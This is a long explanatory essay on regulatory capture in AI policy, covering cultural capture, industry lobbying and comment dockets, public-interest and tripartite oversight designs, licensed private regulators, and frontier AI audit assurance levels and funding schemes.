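An AI regulator could face the same difficulty with a developer's safety tests. Suppose it must decide whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and it sees only the developer's own results. The developer reports that the model completed 30 of 100 test tasks, and stricter safeguards apply only if a model completes at least 50. The figure is accurate, but the developer chose the tasks and tested the model without the search tools that customers will have. With those tools, the model might complete 70. The regulator won't discover this unless it can run the test itself or knows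 to ask about the tools. If the developer also sends a 2,000-page appendix, the regulator's few specialists may spend their time reading it instead of asking about the tools.

### Deferring to the people who build the models

Officials may also trust an argument because of who makes it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) calls this cultural capture and argues that it can influence an official who would never take a bribe and doesn't want an industry job.

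James Kwak, a law professor, developed the idea to explain why American regulators had been so sympathetic to banks before the 2008 financial crisis. He describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the agency that regulated the bank.

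Psychologists and economists have found that status affects people's behaviour even when it is irrelevant. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also cites a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs, although skill at catching turtles is little evidence of political judgment.

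The people who build AI models have a similar advantage. A legislator has good reason to trust an engineer about how a company trains a model, but the engineer may know no more than anyone else about who should pay when the model causes harm. If the legislator is impressed enough to defer on both questions, the company gains influence that its expertise doesn't justify. Kwak expects such pressures to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, as is the case in much of AI policy.

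*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach argues that participants used stories about AI's past and future to support particular forms of regulation, and to portray the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American. The witness list is weak evidence of undue deference to industry, because a senator may invite engineers for their relevant knowledge.

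Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) adds that regulatory decisions always have more than enough possible causes and that data on officials' social ties are hard to find. He still thinks ignoring the problem would be a mistake, because agencies would then protect themselves against bribery and little else. The experiments support him up to a point, since they show that status can sway people in short games, but an official who spends months on a rule, with lawyers and opponents checking the work, may be harder to sway.

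### Should AI companies help write the rules?

Several researchers believe that the AI industry is already weakening its own oversight. Abeba Birhane and six co-authors examined news coverage of AI policy events for signs of corporate capture. According to the AI Accountability Lab's summary of the study, the most common patterns included the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and companies violating antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law or interpreting it in contentious ways. The researchers also blame governments, reporting that some officials own shares in companies they regulate, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025.

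The researchers propose a stricter separation of public and private interests, with binding rules for meetings between government and industry. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they acknowledge that they can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. Their accusation against governments makes such a link harder to establish, because a politician who already wants lighter rules may adopt them without any pressure from companies.

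Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use claims about safety to steer oversight towards voluntary standards. For example, a developer might publish its own safety tests and then persuade legislators to require only that companies follow their published policies. A regulator could fully enforce that law and still be unable to object when the developer relaxed its policy. On this view, even a company that constantly talks about danger may be weakening regulation. Voluntary standards can still be useful when nobody knows enough to write good binding ones, so the concern is strongest where companies offer them instead of a workable law.

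Jeff Hauser, founder of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, wants to keep AI companies out of drafting the rules altogether. Chalfant (2026), in Semafor's *Debatable*, quotes him as saying that AI companies "should be the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Hauser argues that companies now exist to enrich their shareholders, so officials can't assume that companies will act in the public's interest. But he accepts that the government should collect as much information from them as possible.

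Vivek Chilukuri, who runs the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replies in the same debate that governments often know too little about AI to ask the right questions. He says the industry has distinct knowledge of what new models can do and how well safety tests work, and that rules that ignored this knowledge would at best fail and could cause harm. He wants government to build its own expertise but expects this to take time. He too worries that campaign finance and the revolving door have damaged trust.

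Nathan Leamer calls it a "dangerous fantasy" to think that officials can regulate AI without working closely with the people who build it. He predicts that such policy would be ignorant and almost immediately obsolete. He also wants academics, voters and others to take part. Leamer leads Build American AI, a group affiliated with the pro-AI political fund Leading the Future, so he has an obvious interest in the industry having access to officials.

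Hauser also wants officials to collect the industry's information, so his disagreement with Chilukuri and Leamer is about whether officials can use it without letting companies shape the rules. Chilukuri's point about questions is a serious problem for Hauser because, in the example of the biological weapons test, a legal power to demand documents would not help a regulator who never thought to ask about search tools. But the regulator could learn about them from an independent researcher or a former employee, and wouldn't need the developer to draft the rule. The case for industry knowledge is a good reason to question companies closely, but a weaker reason to let them choose the threshold at which stricter safeguards apply.

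### Telling a weak rule from a justified light one

A light rule may be the right one. Suppose a proposed safety test would cost developers $50 million a year. If it would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year, legislators should reject it, even if companies lobbied them to. But the same lobbying could also lead them to reject a test that would prevent $200 million of harm a year, which would leave society $150 million a year worse off.

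A later disaster doesn't prove regulatory capture either. Kwak points out that a sensible policy can fail through bad luck, and that much of the banking deregulation before 2008 rested on arguments that were plausible at the time.

An agency's failure to follow its own rules is better evidence of capture than a bad outcome is. In 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision let the mortgage lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection, which made the lender look healthier than it was and helped it avoid further restrictions. The argument that free markets lower the cost of credit can't justify allowing the backdating. Similarly, a general belief in light regulation would not justify an AI regulator letting a developer change the date or conditions of a required safety test.

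Researchers can examine an openly lenient rule by comparing the reason officials gave for adopting it with what they did when the facts changed. If officials exempted a kind of model because it seemed harmless, and kept the exemption after good evidence of danger appeared, their original reason no longer explains the exemption. Industry pressure might explain it, but so might inertia or political deadlock. Earlier drafts and meeting records could show whether officials changed the text after a company asked them to, and whether anyone else had asked for the same change.

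Estimating the harm is the hardest part, because the companies may hold much of the evidence. In the example above, a developer that wanted to avoid the test would have good reason to favour the $20 million estimate, and officials might have no other estimate. Legislators who are unsure could pass a light rule that still requires developers to report serious incidents and give outside researchers access to test data. Later legislators would then have some way to find out whether the rule was too weak.

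## The view that oversight can be designed to serve the public

Stigler expected industries to acquire the regulation they want, and Carpenter and Moss describe how industries weaken regulation they oppose. Other writers accept that companies will try to influence their overseers, and ask how to design oversight bodies that can resist. They start from public-interest theory, which holds that regulation exists to correct market failures and can serve the public.

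### Correcting market failures

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou set out the reasoning in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Markets go wrong when the people who make a decision don't bear all its costs. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million by releasing a model early, but the release would cause $80 million of damage to other companies' computers. Society as a whole would lose $30 million. A tax equal to the damage, or a rule requiring better safeguards, would remove the reason to release early. Pigou also warned that governments might get this wrong, because public authorities suffer from ignorance, pressure from special interests and corruption.

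James Landis, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *The Administrative Process* (1938) that expert agencies should supervise modern industries because legislatures and courts could not. Legislators move from subject to subject, and judges see only the disputes that reach them. An expert agency could study one industry continuously, write rules for it and decide cases itself. Landis later lost some of this confidence. In a 1960 report for President-elect Kennedy, he complained that constant contact with industry representatives gave agencies the industry's outlook.

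Public-interest theory still has defenders. The economist Andrei Shleifer argues that regulation spread in the twentieth century because courts were an inefficient and costly way to control business. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* disputes this because bias and broken commitments affect regulators as well as courts.

Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, compared the theory that regulation serves the public with what governments had regulated. If regulation corrected market failures, it would appear mainly in industries with monopolies or with large costs to outsiders. Some fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Influential groups had often wanted the bad results of regulation, which weakens the defence that agencies had good aims but were badly managed. The telephone company AT&T, for example, pressed for state regulation because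 it wanted to end competition.

Posner's deeper objection was that the theory has "no linkage or mechanism" that turns an idea of the public interest into law. Economists can explain how self-interested buyers and sellers produce an efficient market, but nobody had explained how self-interested voters would produce efficient laws. If a law gives 51 voters $10 each and costs the other 49 $20 each, a majority gains by supporting it even though it does $980 of harm and only $510 of good.

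Posner saw two possible ways around the problem. Ronald Coase had suggested that people may be less selfish as voters than as shoppers, because someone who votes to exploit fellow citizens has to face what that means. The second possibility was that, because only two American parties matter, their leaders may have enough freedom to impose their own idea of the public interest. Neither is very reassuring, because voters may not see the harm their votes do and leaders may be wrong about what the public interest is.

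But Posner also criticised the theory that industries capture their regulators. It didn't explain why only the regulated industry could influence an agency, and agencies often favoured the industry's customers. If several groups can win, the outcome may depend on the rules for who takes part, who pays and who can sue. Designers of oversight try to change those rules so that regulation serves the public.

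### Planning for people without lobbyists

City planners faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when American cities were demolishing poor districts to rebuild them. A public agency would usually draw up a single plan, and residents could do little but object. Paul Davidoff, a planner and lawyer, argued in *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning* (1965) that no plan is neutral, because each one favours some people's values over others'. He wanted planners to work for particular groups, especially poor ones, as lawyers work for clients. Each group could then propose its own plan, and the agency would have to compare them. Public-interest planning combines this idea with Landis's, so that both expert bodies and advocates for people without lobbyists shape public decisions.

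An advocate can change which facts officials look at. Suppose a government wants to use an AI model to screen applications for disability benefits, and the developer proposes to measure how often the model agrees with past decisions. An engineer working for the claimants could point out that many past decisions were wrong, and propose measuring how often the model rejects people who would win on appeal.

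In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the federal housing department, ranked forms of participation on eight rungs by how much power they give people. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over, or they treat people's complaints as a kind of illness. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can receive information and give their views but have no assurance that officials will act. Real power begins with partnership and rises through delegated power to citizen control.

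By this measure, many of the ways the public can take part in AI policy are weak. A chance to comment on a proposed rule is consultation, and one consumer seat on a 15-member advisory board is probably placation. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed supported formal comment periods, but Wagner found that companies can dominate them by sending more material than anyone else can answer.

The political scientist Frances Fox Piven objected in 1970 that advocacy planning drew poor communities into slow technical work and away from protest, which had won them more. AI policy has the same difficulty. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than their opponents. An advocate with technical training can answer them, but may also come to treat a dispute about who should bear a risk as mainly technical.

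### Tripartism as a game

Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Tripartism* (1991) and their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed that a chosen public-interest group receive all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue the firm. They used a game-theoretic model to explain the effect.

The game has two players, a regulator and a firm. The firm can comply with the spirit of the rules or look for ways to evade them. The regulator can be flexible, overlooking trivial breaches, or strict, enforcing every detail. In this example, the first number in each cell is the firm's score, and the second is the regulator's, which also stands for the benefit to the public.

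| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Firm evades | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The firm does better by evading whatever the regulator does, and the regulator does better by being strict whatever the firm does, so each ends up with 2 points when both could have had 4.

Repeated meetings can sustain cooperation between a regulator and a firm. Suppose a firm that evades the rules gains 1 point now but loses 2 points in every later meeting if the regulator becomes strict. Cooperation can last if each side gives the next meeting at least a third of the weight it gives the present one. That weight is the chance of meeting again multiplied by a discount factor for the future. If the same inspector has an 80% chance of returning and the discount factor is 0.9, the weight is 0.72,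 which is enough. If the agency rotates its inspectors to keep them from growing too close to firms, and the chance falls to 30%, the weight is 0.27 and cooperation breaks down. Common protections against capture can therefore destroy the trust that makes regulation work well.

Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as a regulator giving some weight to the firm's score. Suppose the weight is 30% and the firm moves first. If the firm complies, the regulator values flexibility at 4 and strictness at 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so it stays flexible. If the firm evades, the regulator values strictness at 2 and flexibility at 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so it punishes the firm. The firm therefore complies, and both get 4. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some capture is desirable because a little sympathy for the firm makes everyone better off. Under the two-part test, this wouldn't count as capture because the public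 gains.

At a weight of 50%, the regulator now values tolerating evasion at 2.5 and punishing it at 2, so it does nothing. The firm evades and collects 5 points, and the public gets none.

A public-interest group can prevent this by suing when the regulator won't. Suppose a successful lawsuit leaves the firm with 2 points, the same as strict enforcement. If the group catches half of all evasion, evading is worth an average of 3.5 points to the firm and complying is worth 4. Complying is the better choice for the firm as long as the group catches more than a third of evasion, even if the regulator never enforces the rules.

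The group could also do harm if it sued complying firms as well as evaders. If those firms lost everything when sued, suing more than half of them would bring the value of compliance below 2 points. Firms would then do better to evade, even if the group caught every evader.

Private lawsuits of this kind have precedents. English law relied on them heavily in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and the US Congress revived them under the False Claims Act. Private parties then brought a spate of cases, mostly against defence contractors suspected of defrauding the government.

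### Guarding the third party

A firm that can capture a regulator may be able to capture a public-interest group too. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite rely on the threat that a rival group will expose any group that grows too friendly with the firm and compete for its seat. They borrow this idea from the economics of contestable markets, in which even a monopolist behaves well if a competitor could easily enter. But they concede that few real markets are so easy to enter.

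They give an example from Australia, where one of them had worked for a federation of consumer groups. The federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees writing technical standards at any time. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for drafts and minutes. The standards association had good reason to warn the federation of problems, because otherwise the federation would probably have found out later and caused trouble.

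Someone also has to choose the group. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss two democratic methods. Political parties could name in their election platforms the groups they would give a seat. Alternatively, each citizen could receive a voucher to direct public money to a group, and the groups that collect the most would get seats. An industry could still pay for a campaign on behalf of a friendly group. The pro-AI group Build American AI could seek vouchers like any other group.

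*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the "subtle and multifarious influences" of interest groups seriously enough. Laffont and Tirole's model partly supports this objection, since its environmentalists sometimes gain when the regulator hides information. Ayres and Braithwaite called their case purely theoretical and asked others to find out where it holds.

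In AI, the biggest practical problem is probably handling sensitive information. A group with the regulator's access would see unpublished test results and perhaps instructions for attacking a model's safeguards. It would need secure computers and staff who could understand the material, and few groups without ties to developers have both. Ayres and Braithwaite also mention that a dominant firm's competitors can act as guardians. Rival AI developers have the expertise and a motive to report one another, though they would have little reason to complain about leniency that benefits them all.

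### Insulating the agency

The law professor Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that lawyers had focused too much on whether the president can dismiss an agency's head, and had neglected other features that help an agency withstand industry pressure.

If an agency needs a new budget every year, legislators who receive industry donations can threaten to cut it. Funding the agency through a fee on companies, fixed by law, would remove that threat, as long as companies can't avoid the fee by choosing another regulator. An official with a fixed term, whom the president can dismiss only for misconduct, can offend a powerful company and keep the job. Rules on appointment can require expertise or a balance between parties, or exclude people who have recently worked for the industry.

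Insulation has drawbacks. Posner thought the annual budget kept agencies efficient because they had to compete for money, and a reputation for hard work helped them do so. He also expected legislators to lose interest in an agency as new problems arose, and guaranteed funding would give them even less reason to monitor it. If companies captured a well-insulated AI regulator, voters would find it harder to fix.

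A later legislature can also remove the protection. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that the bureau would not need an annual budget vote. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will, and in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

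### Public safeguards proposed for AI

Wei and colleagues recommend several safeguards and match them to the ways in which companies influence policy:

- In-house expertise counters information capture. A regulator with its own engineers could rerun a developer's biological weapons test with search tools switched on. It matters who pays the engineers, however, because some government posts depend on outside money and companies can supply it.
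- Public computing counters influence through universities. Academics who study large models often need a company's computers, which may lead them to choose research that is useful to the company.
- Independent funding protects think tanks, university laboratories and private auditors, which companies could otherwise use to influence officials indirectly.
- Public advocates counter agenda-setting. An advocate is most useful before a draft law exists, since an early draft fixes how everyone later sees the problem.
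- Cooling-off periods, during which former officials may not work for the industry, slow the revolving door. Government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to judge which jobs create a conflict.
- Lobbying disclosure exposes private meetings and gifts. Because senior European Commission officials register their meetings, outsiders could calculate that 77% of those on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

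Some of these safeguards work against each other. A long cooling-off period may discourage engineers from joining the government, which needs their expertise, and wider consultation slows down rules that already lag behind the technology. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure alone would be enough. One had attended dinners where the hosts stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition".

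Capture through shared culture is the hardest kind to prevent. Many of the experts thought no targeted measure would work against it. Wei and colleagues collect some suggestions, such as hiring officials from varied backgrounds and warning them about the influence of status, but these are modest and difficult to enforce.

### Licensing private regulators

Some writers doubt that governments can ever hire enough engineers. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that private companies regulate AI developers and that the government regulate those private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the developers the scheme would cover.

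Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems at once. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but if they leave the details to industry standards bodies, private engineers end up making political choices, such as what counts as unfair discrimination. The public can't easily check those choices. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 international standards on AI and had to agree not to share them.

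Under their scheme the government decides what regulation must achieve, and private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve it. They work through the example of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed company to attack its models and look for weaknesses.
2. A panel of experts defines the goal, such as high confidence that the best known attacks can't make a model useful to terrorists seeking certain toxins.
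3. Testing companies apply for licences and show the panel that their methods meet the goal.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed company, pays it, and can later switch to another.
5. The panel keeps checking the testing companies and can suspend or revoke a licence.

A private regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a developer might meet every country's requirements with one set of tests while each country kept its own goals. Each government would also have less to oversee, since it might watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

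### Competing on leniency

Private regulators would depend on the companies they regulate for their income. Suppose two of them charge $2 million each, and a developer expects the stricter one to delay its next model at a cost of $100 million. The developer will choose the lenient one, even if it charges ten times as much. The strict regulator must then relax its standards or lose its customers.

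Hadfield and Clark accept that regulators could be captured. They cite as warnings the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and the underfunded American aviation regulator, which let Boeing certify much of its own work. They reply that a regulator's licence would depend on its results. If every regulator must meet the same public goal, they can compete on cost and speed but not on leniency, and each has a reason to report a rival that cheats.

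The strength of this reply depends on whether the government can measure results. A self-driving car regulator whose clients have too many crashes will soon stand out. But ten years may pass without a biological attack whether a tester is careful or careless. The panel would have to judge testers' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need technical staff and a secure budget.

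Another difficulty is that regulators would have only a few frontier developers to share. Losing one might put a regulator out of business, whereas a regulator with 1,000 clients could survive the loss. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a particular kind of AI. Their scheme therefore seems better suited to the many businesses that use AI in hiring or banking than to the few that build the most capable models.

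Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled how a government should pay private regulators. In their simulations, a regulator can invest in good tests or save the money, and AI companies see which it has done before deciding how careful to be. A bounty for each unsafe company caught gives the regulator no reason to invest. Suppose good tests cost a regulator 1 unit and the bounty is 3. Companies that face good tests behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses 1. A regulator without good tests also catches nobody but loses nothing.

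Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour. With the same numbers, a good regulator receives 3, spends 1 and keeps 2. A careless one keeps all 3 if nobody notices its failures. If the government discovers more than a third of them, the careless regulator keeps less than 2 on average, and good testing becomes the better choice. Bova and colleagues point out that the scheme still needs a government that watches for these failures. Their model also assigns each company a regulator, so it can't show whether companies would choose lenient ones if they could.

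A public body could make lenient regulators easier to spot. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests that a government coordinator could collect standardised reports from all licensed regulators to detect risks building up across the industry. The same reports might reveal a regulator that finds far fewer problems than its rivals do in similar models.

### Four levels of assurance

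*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system closer to financial auditing. Private auditors would check developers' safety and security claims using unpublished company information. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, which would gain business from such a system.

An audit can be right about a model and wrong about the company. The public version of a model may be well protected while staff use a riskier version internally, or thieves may be able to copy the model and run it without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and to state how much confidence their work supports. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

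| Level | Typical length | Access | What it could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to models, safety records and staff | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | $1 million or more |
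| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the first already achievable and expected the second to be ready by mid-2026. The third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only with large investments.

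The levels could limit one kind of information capture. At the first level, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust, and an official who hears only that a model "passed an independent audit" wouldn't know this. If the official also knew the audit's level, they would know that it could not have detected intentional concealment.

The rules on independence also become stricter at higher levels. At the first level, auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest. At the second, they must also observe cooling-off periods and avoid depending on one client for too much of their income. At the third, someone other than the audited company must pay them.

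### Auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose adding a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. It would write standards for auditors, which the government would have to approve. It would also inspect auditors' work and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. As a private body, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it hire people who understand AI.

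The body could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Suppose it did this for one audit in five, and an auditor caught hiding a problem would lose $50 million of future business. If repeat audits always found such problems, hiding one would cost the auditor an expected $10 million, so a developer's offer of a $5 million contract in return for silence would not be enough.

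Companies could try to capture this body as well. Brundage and colleagues propose giving people from outside both the AI and auditing industries significant representation on its board, funding it from several sources, and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. An extra layer of oversight helps only if it answers to different people from the layer below, because developers who paid for both the auditor and its inspector could put pressure on both.

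### Who should pay for the tests

Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may hope the company will hire it again. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or the businesses that buy AI for high-stakes work. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which would work best, but they call for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

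In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) favour a shared fund. Each leading developer would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. The same rate applied to PJ Media's projection of all AI infrastructure spending in 2026 would raise about $350 million to $435 million.

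The fund would stop a developer that disliked a finding from hiring a more agreeable assessor next time. But the developers as a group would still supply most of the money, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should set up the fund. If contributions were voluntary, several companies could threaten to stop contributing together unless the fund chose more lenient assessors. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would need a law, and the companies could lobby over the rate and who runs the fund.

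Insurers have their own reason to want accurate tests, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. That reason is strongest for harms they can afford to cover. An insurer with $5 billion in assets can't pay for a $500 billion disaster, so it has less reason to pay for tests that distinguish a $50 billion danger from a $500 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie also expect AI risks to be hard to insure because of their global scale, and think insurance would work only alongside strong liability laws.

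## Whether AI companies have made the rules stricter or weaker

Stigler's theory predicts that the largest AI companies will ask for strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If corrosive capture is the greater danger, they will instead ask for weak rules or none. The evidence so far fits the second prediction better. But some companies have backed new rules, and it is rarely clear that a company's request decided the outcome.

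### What experts feared in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not contact anyone who worked at the time for a company that builds general-purpose models.

Most of these experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those were sceptical. One said AI developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, so they weren't trying to keep competitors out. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions. The first reason is weaker now that the leading developers have large businesses to protect.

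The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One believed that some companies sincerely want to protect the public. Another suspected that large companies want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that companies which favour regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, and a congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. A company can therefore endorse a bill while its trade association tries to defeat it.

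Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. Their views are useful because so much lobbying happens in private, but they are the opinions of a small group that the researchers found through searches and referrals. The interviewer also showed them a table of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some answers. Nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so their answers were mostly predictions.

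### Counting influence in news reports

The AI Accountability Lab study looked for its 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from the researchers' own collection. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, chosen to cover three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The study found 249 instances of the patterns, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

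The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44, and none of the same patterns for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, so another team might reach a very different total.

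The count doesn't show whether companies wanted stricter or weaker rules, because the lobbying label covers both. Some other patterns, such as exaggerating what a technology can do, might not affect any rule. The recorded justifications are more informative. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. Both are arguments for weaker rules, though the study can't show whether they worked.

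### What businesses tell agencies in writing

Wagner warned that companies can overwhelm an agency with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in AI policy. They collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal dockets, the files agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. Removing very short comments, duplicates and attachments left 2,664. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited.

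Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that industry probably does not gain an information advantage through public comments alone.

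They had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health policy. Instead, 38 organisations of several kinds, including 13 civil society groups, produced 55% of all self-citations.

These results are evidence against one form of information capture, but only in the formal comment process. A company that has discussed a draft with officials may have little reason to cite many sources in its public comment. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. The business category also covers every kind of company, so its results may reveal little about the few that build frontier models.

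Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation. They cite Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a comment at length mainly to protect itself in court.

### Do larger companies want stricter rules?

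The best evidence for Stigler's prediction comes from outside AI. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) studied the disclosure reports that American lobbyists must file. They narrowed almost 2.3 million reports from 1999 to 2020 to the 127,850 that dealt with relevant kinds of regulation and came from companies with public accounts.

The reports have no box for whether a company supports or opposes a rule, and searching for the word "support" can mislead. One company reported supporting a resolution against an environmental agency's findings on greenhouse gases, so it probably opposed the regulation. Macedoni and Weinberger therefore read 3,086 reports themselves and used them to train a program to classify the rest. In 1,434 of the reports they read, the company favoured stricter rules, in 387 it opposed them, and in the others its position was unclear.

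Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), in a later version of *Lobbying for Regulations*, confirmed the main result with more than 20,000 classified reports. Larger companies were more likely to support strict rules, especially in concentrated industries. In ProMarket, they estimate that a company at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support strict rules than one at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. They give the example of Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, which supported a 2009 law to regulate tobacco while smaller makers opposed it.

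Their explanation applies only to fixed costs, such as the cost of a safety audit, which burden smaller rivals more. A cost that grows with sales, such as a tax on each chatbot conversation, gives large companies no such advantage, so the model predicts that companies of every size will resist it.

The overall level of support is uncertain. Among reports with a clear position, it was 79% in those Macedoni and Weinberger read themselves, but about 97% in those their 2024 program classified. Klement, in *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, summarises the figure as about two-thirds. The comparison between large and small companies may still hold if the program's mistakes are unrelated to company size. But most reports state no clear position, and companies may be more willing to put support in writing than opposition.

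For frontier AI, the results lead to conflicting predictions. The industry is concentrated, which should make its leaders favour strict rules. But Macedoni and Weinberger also found that companies with a lot of physical capital and debt tend to oppose strict rules, particularly if their equipment is hard to repurpose. Frontier developers depend on enormous data centres, although they could rent the computers to others. The study's data also end before ChatGPT appeared. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

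### Lobbying budgets

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 168% between 2022 and 2025, according to research by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cited in Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts anyone whose disclosures mention artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so its count may include lobbyists for carmakers and hospitals.

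In Brussels, the largest technology companies and associations declare spending €73 million a year on lobbying, more than any other sector, according to LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026). Finance is second with €66.75 million. The technology total covers lobbying on a wide range of technology policy. Both totals leave out smaller spenders, because the study included only the 173 or so organisations that spend more than €1 million a year, according to Daniel Freund's *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026).

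Lobbying budgets don't show what companies asked for, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. The industry's clearest common goal in the United States is a single federal framework that would override state laws. In 2025 its allies in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* reports that the provision was removed from the bill after Senate Republicans objected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump later signed an executive order against state AI laws. The AI Accountability Lab study describes the order as a ban, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. The industry failed to get the law it most wanted, even with a sympathetic president whose party controlled Congress.

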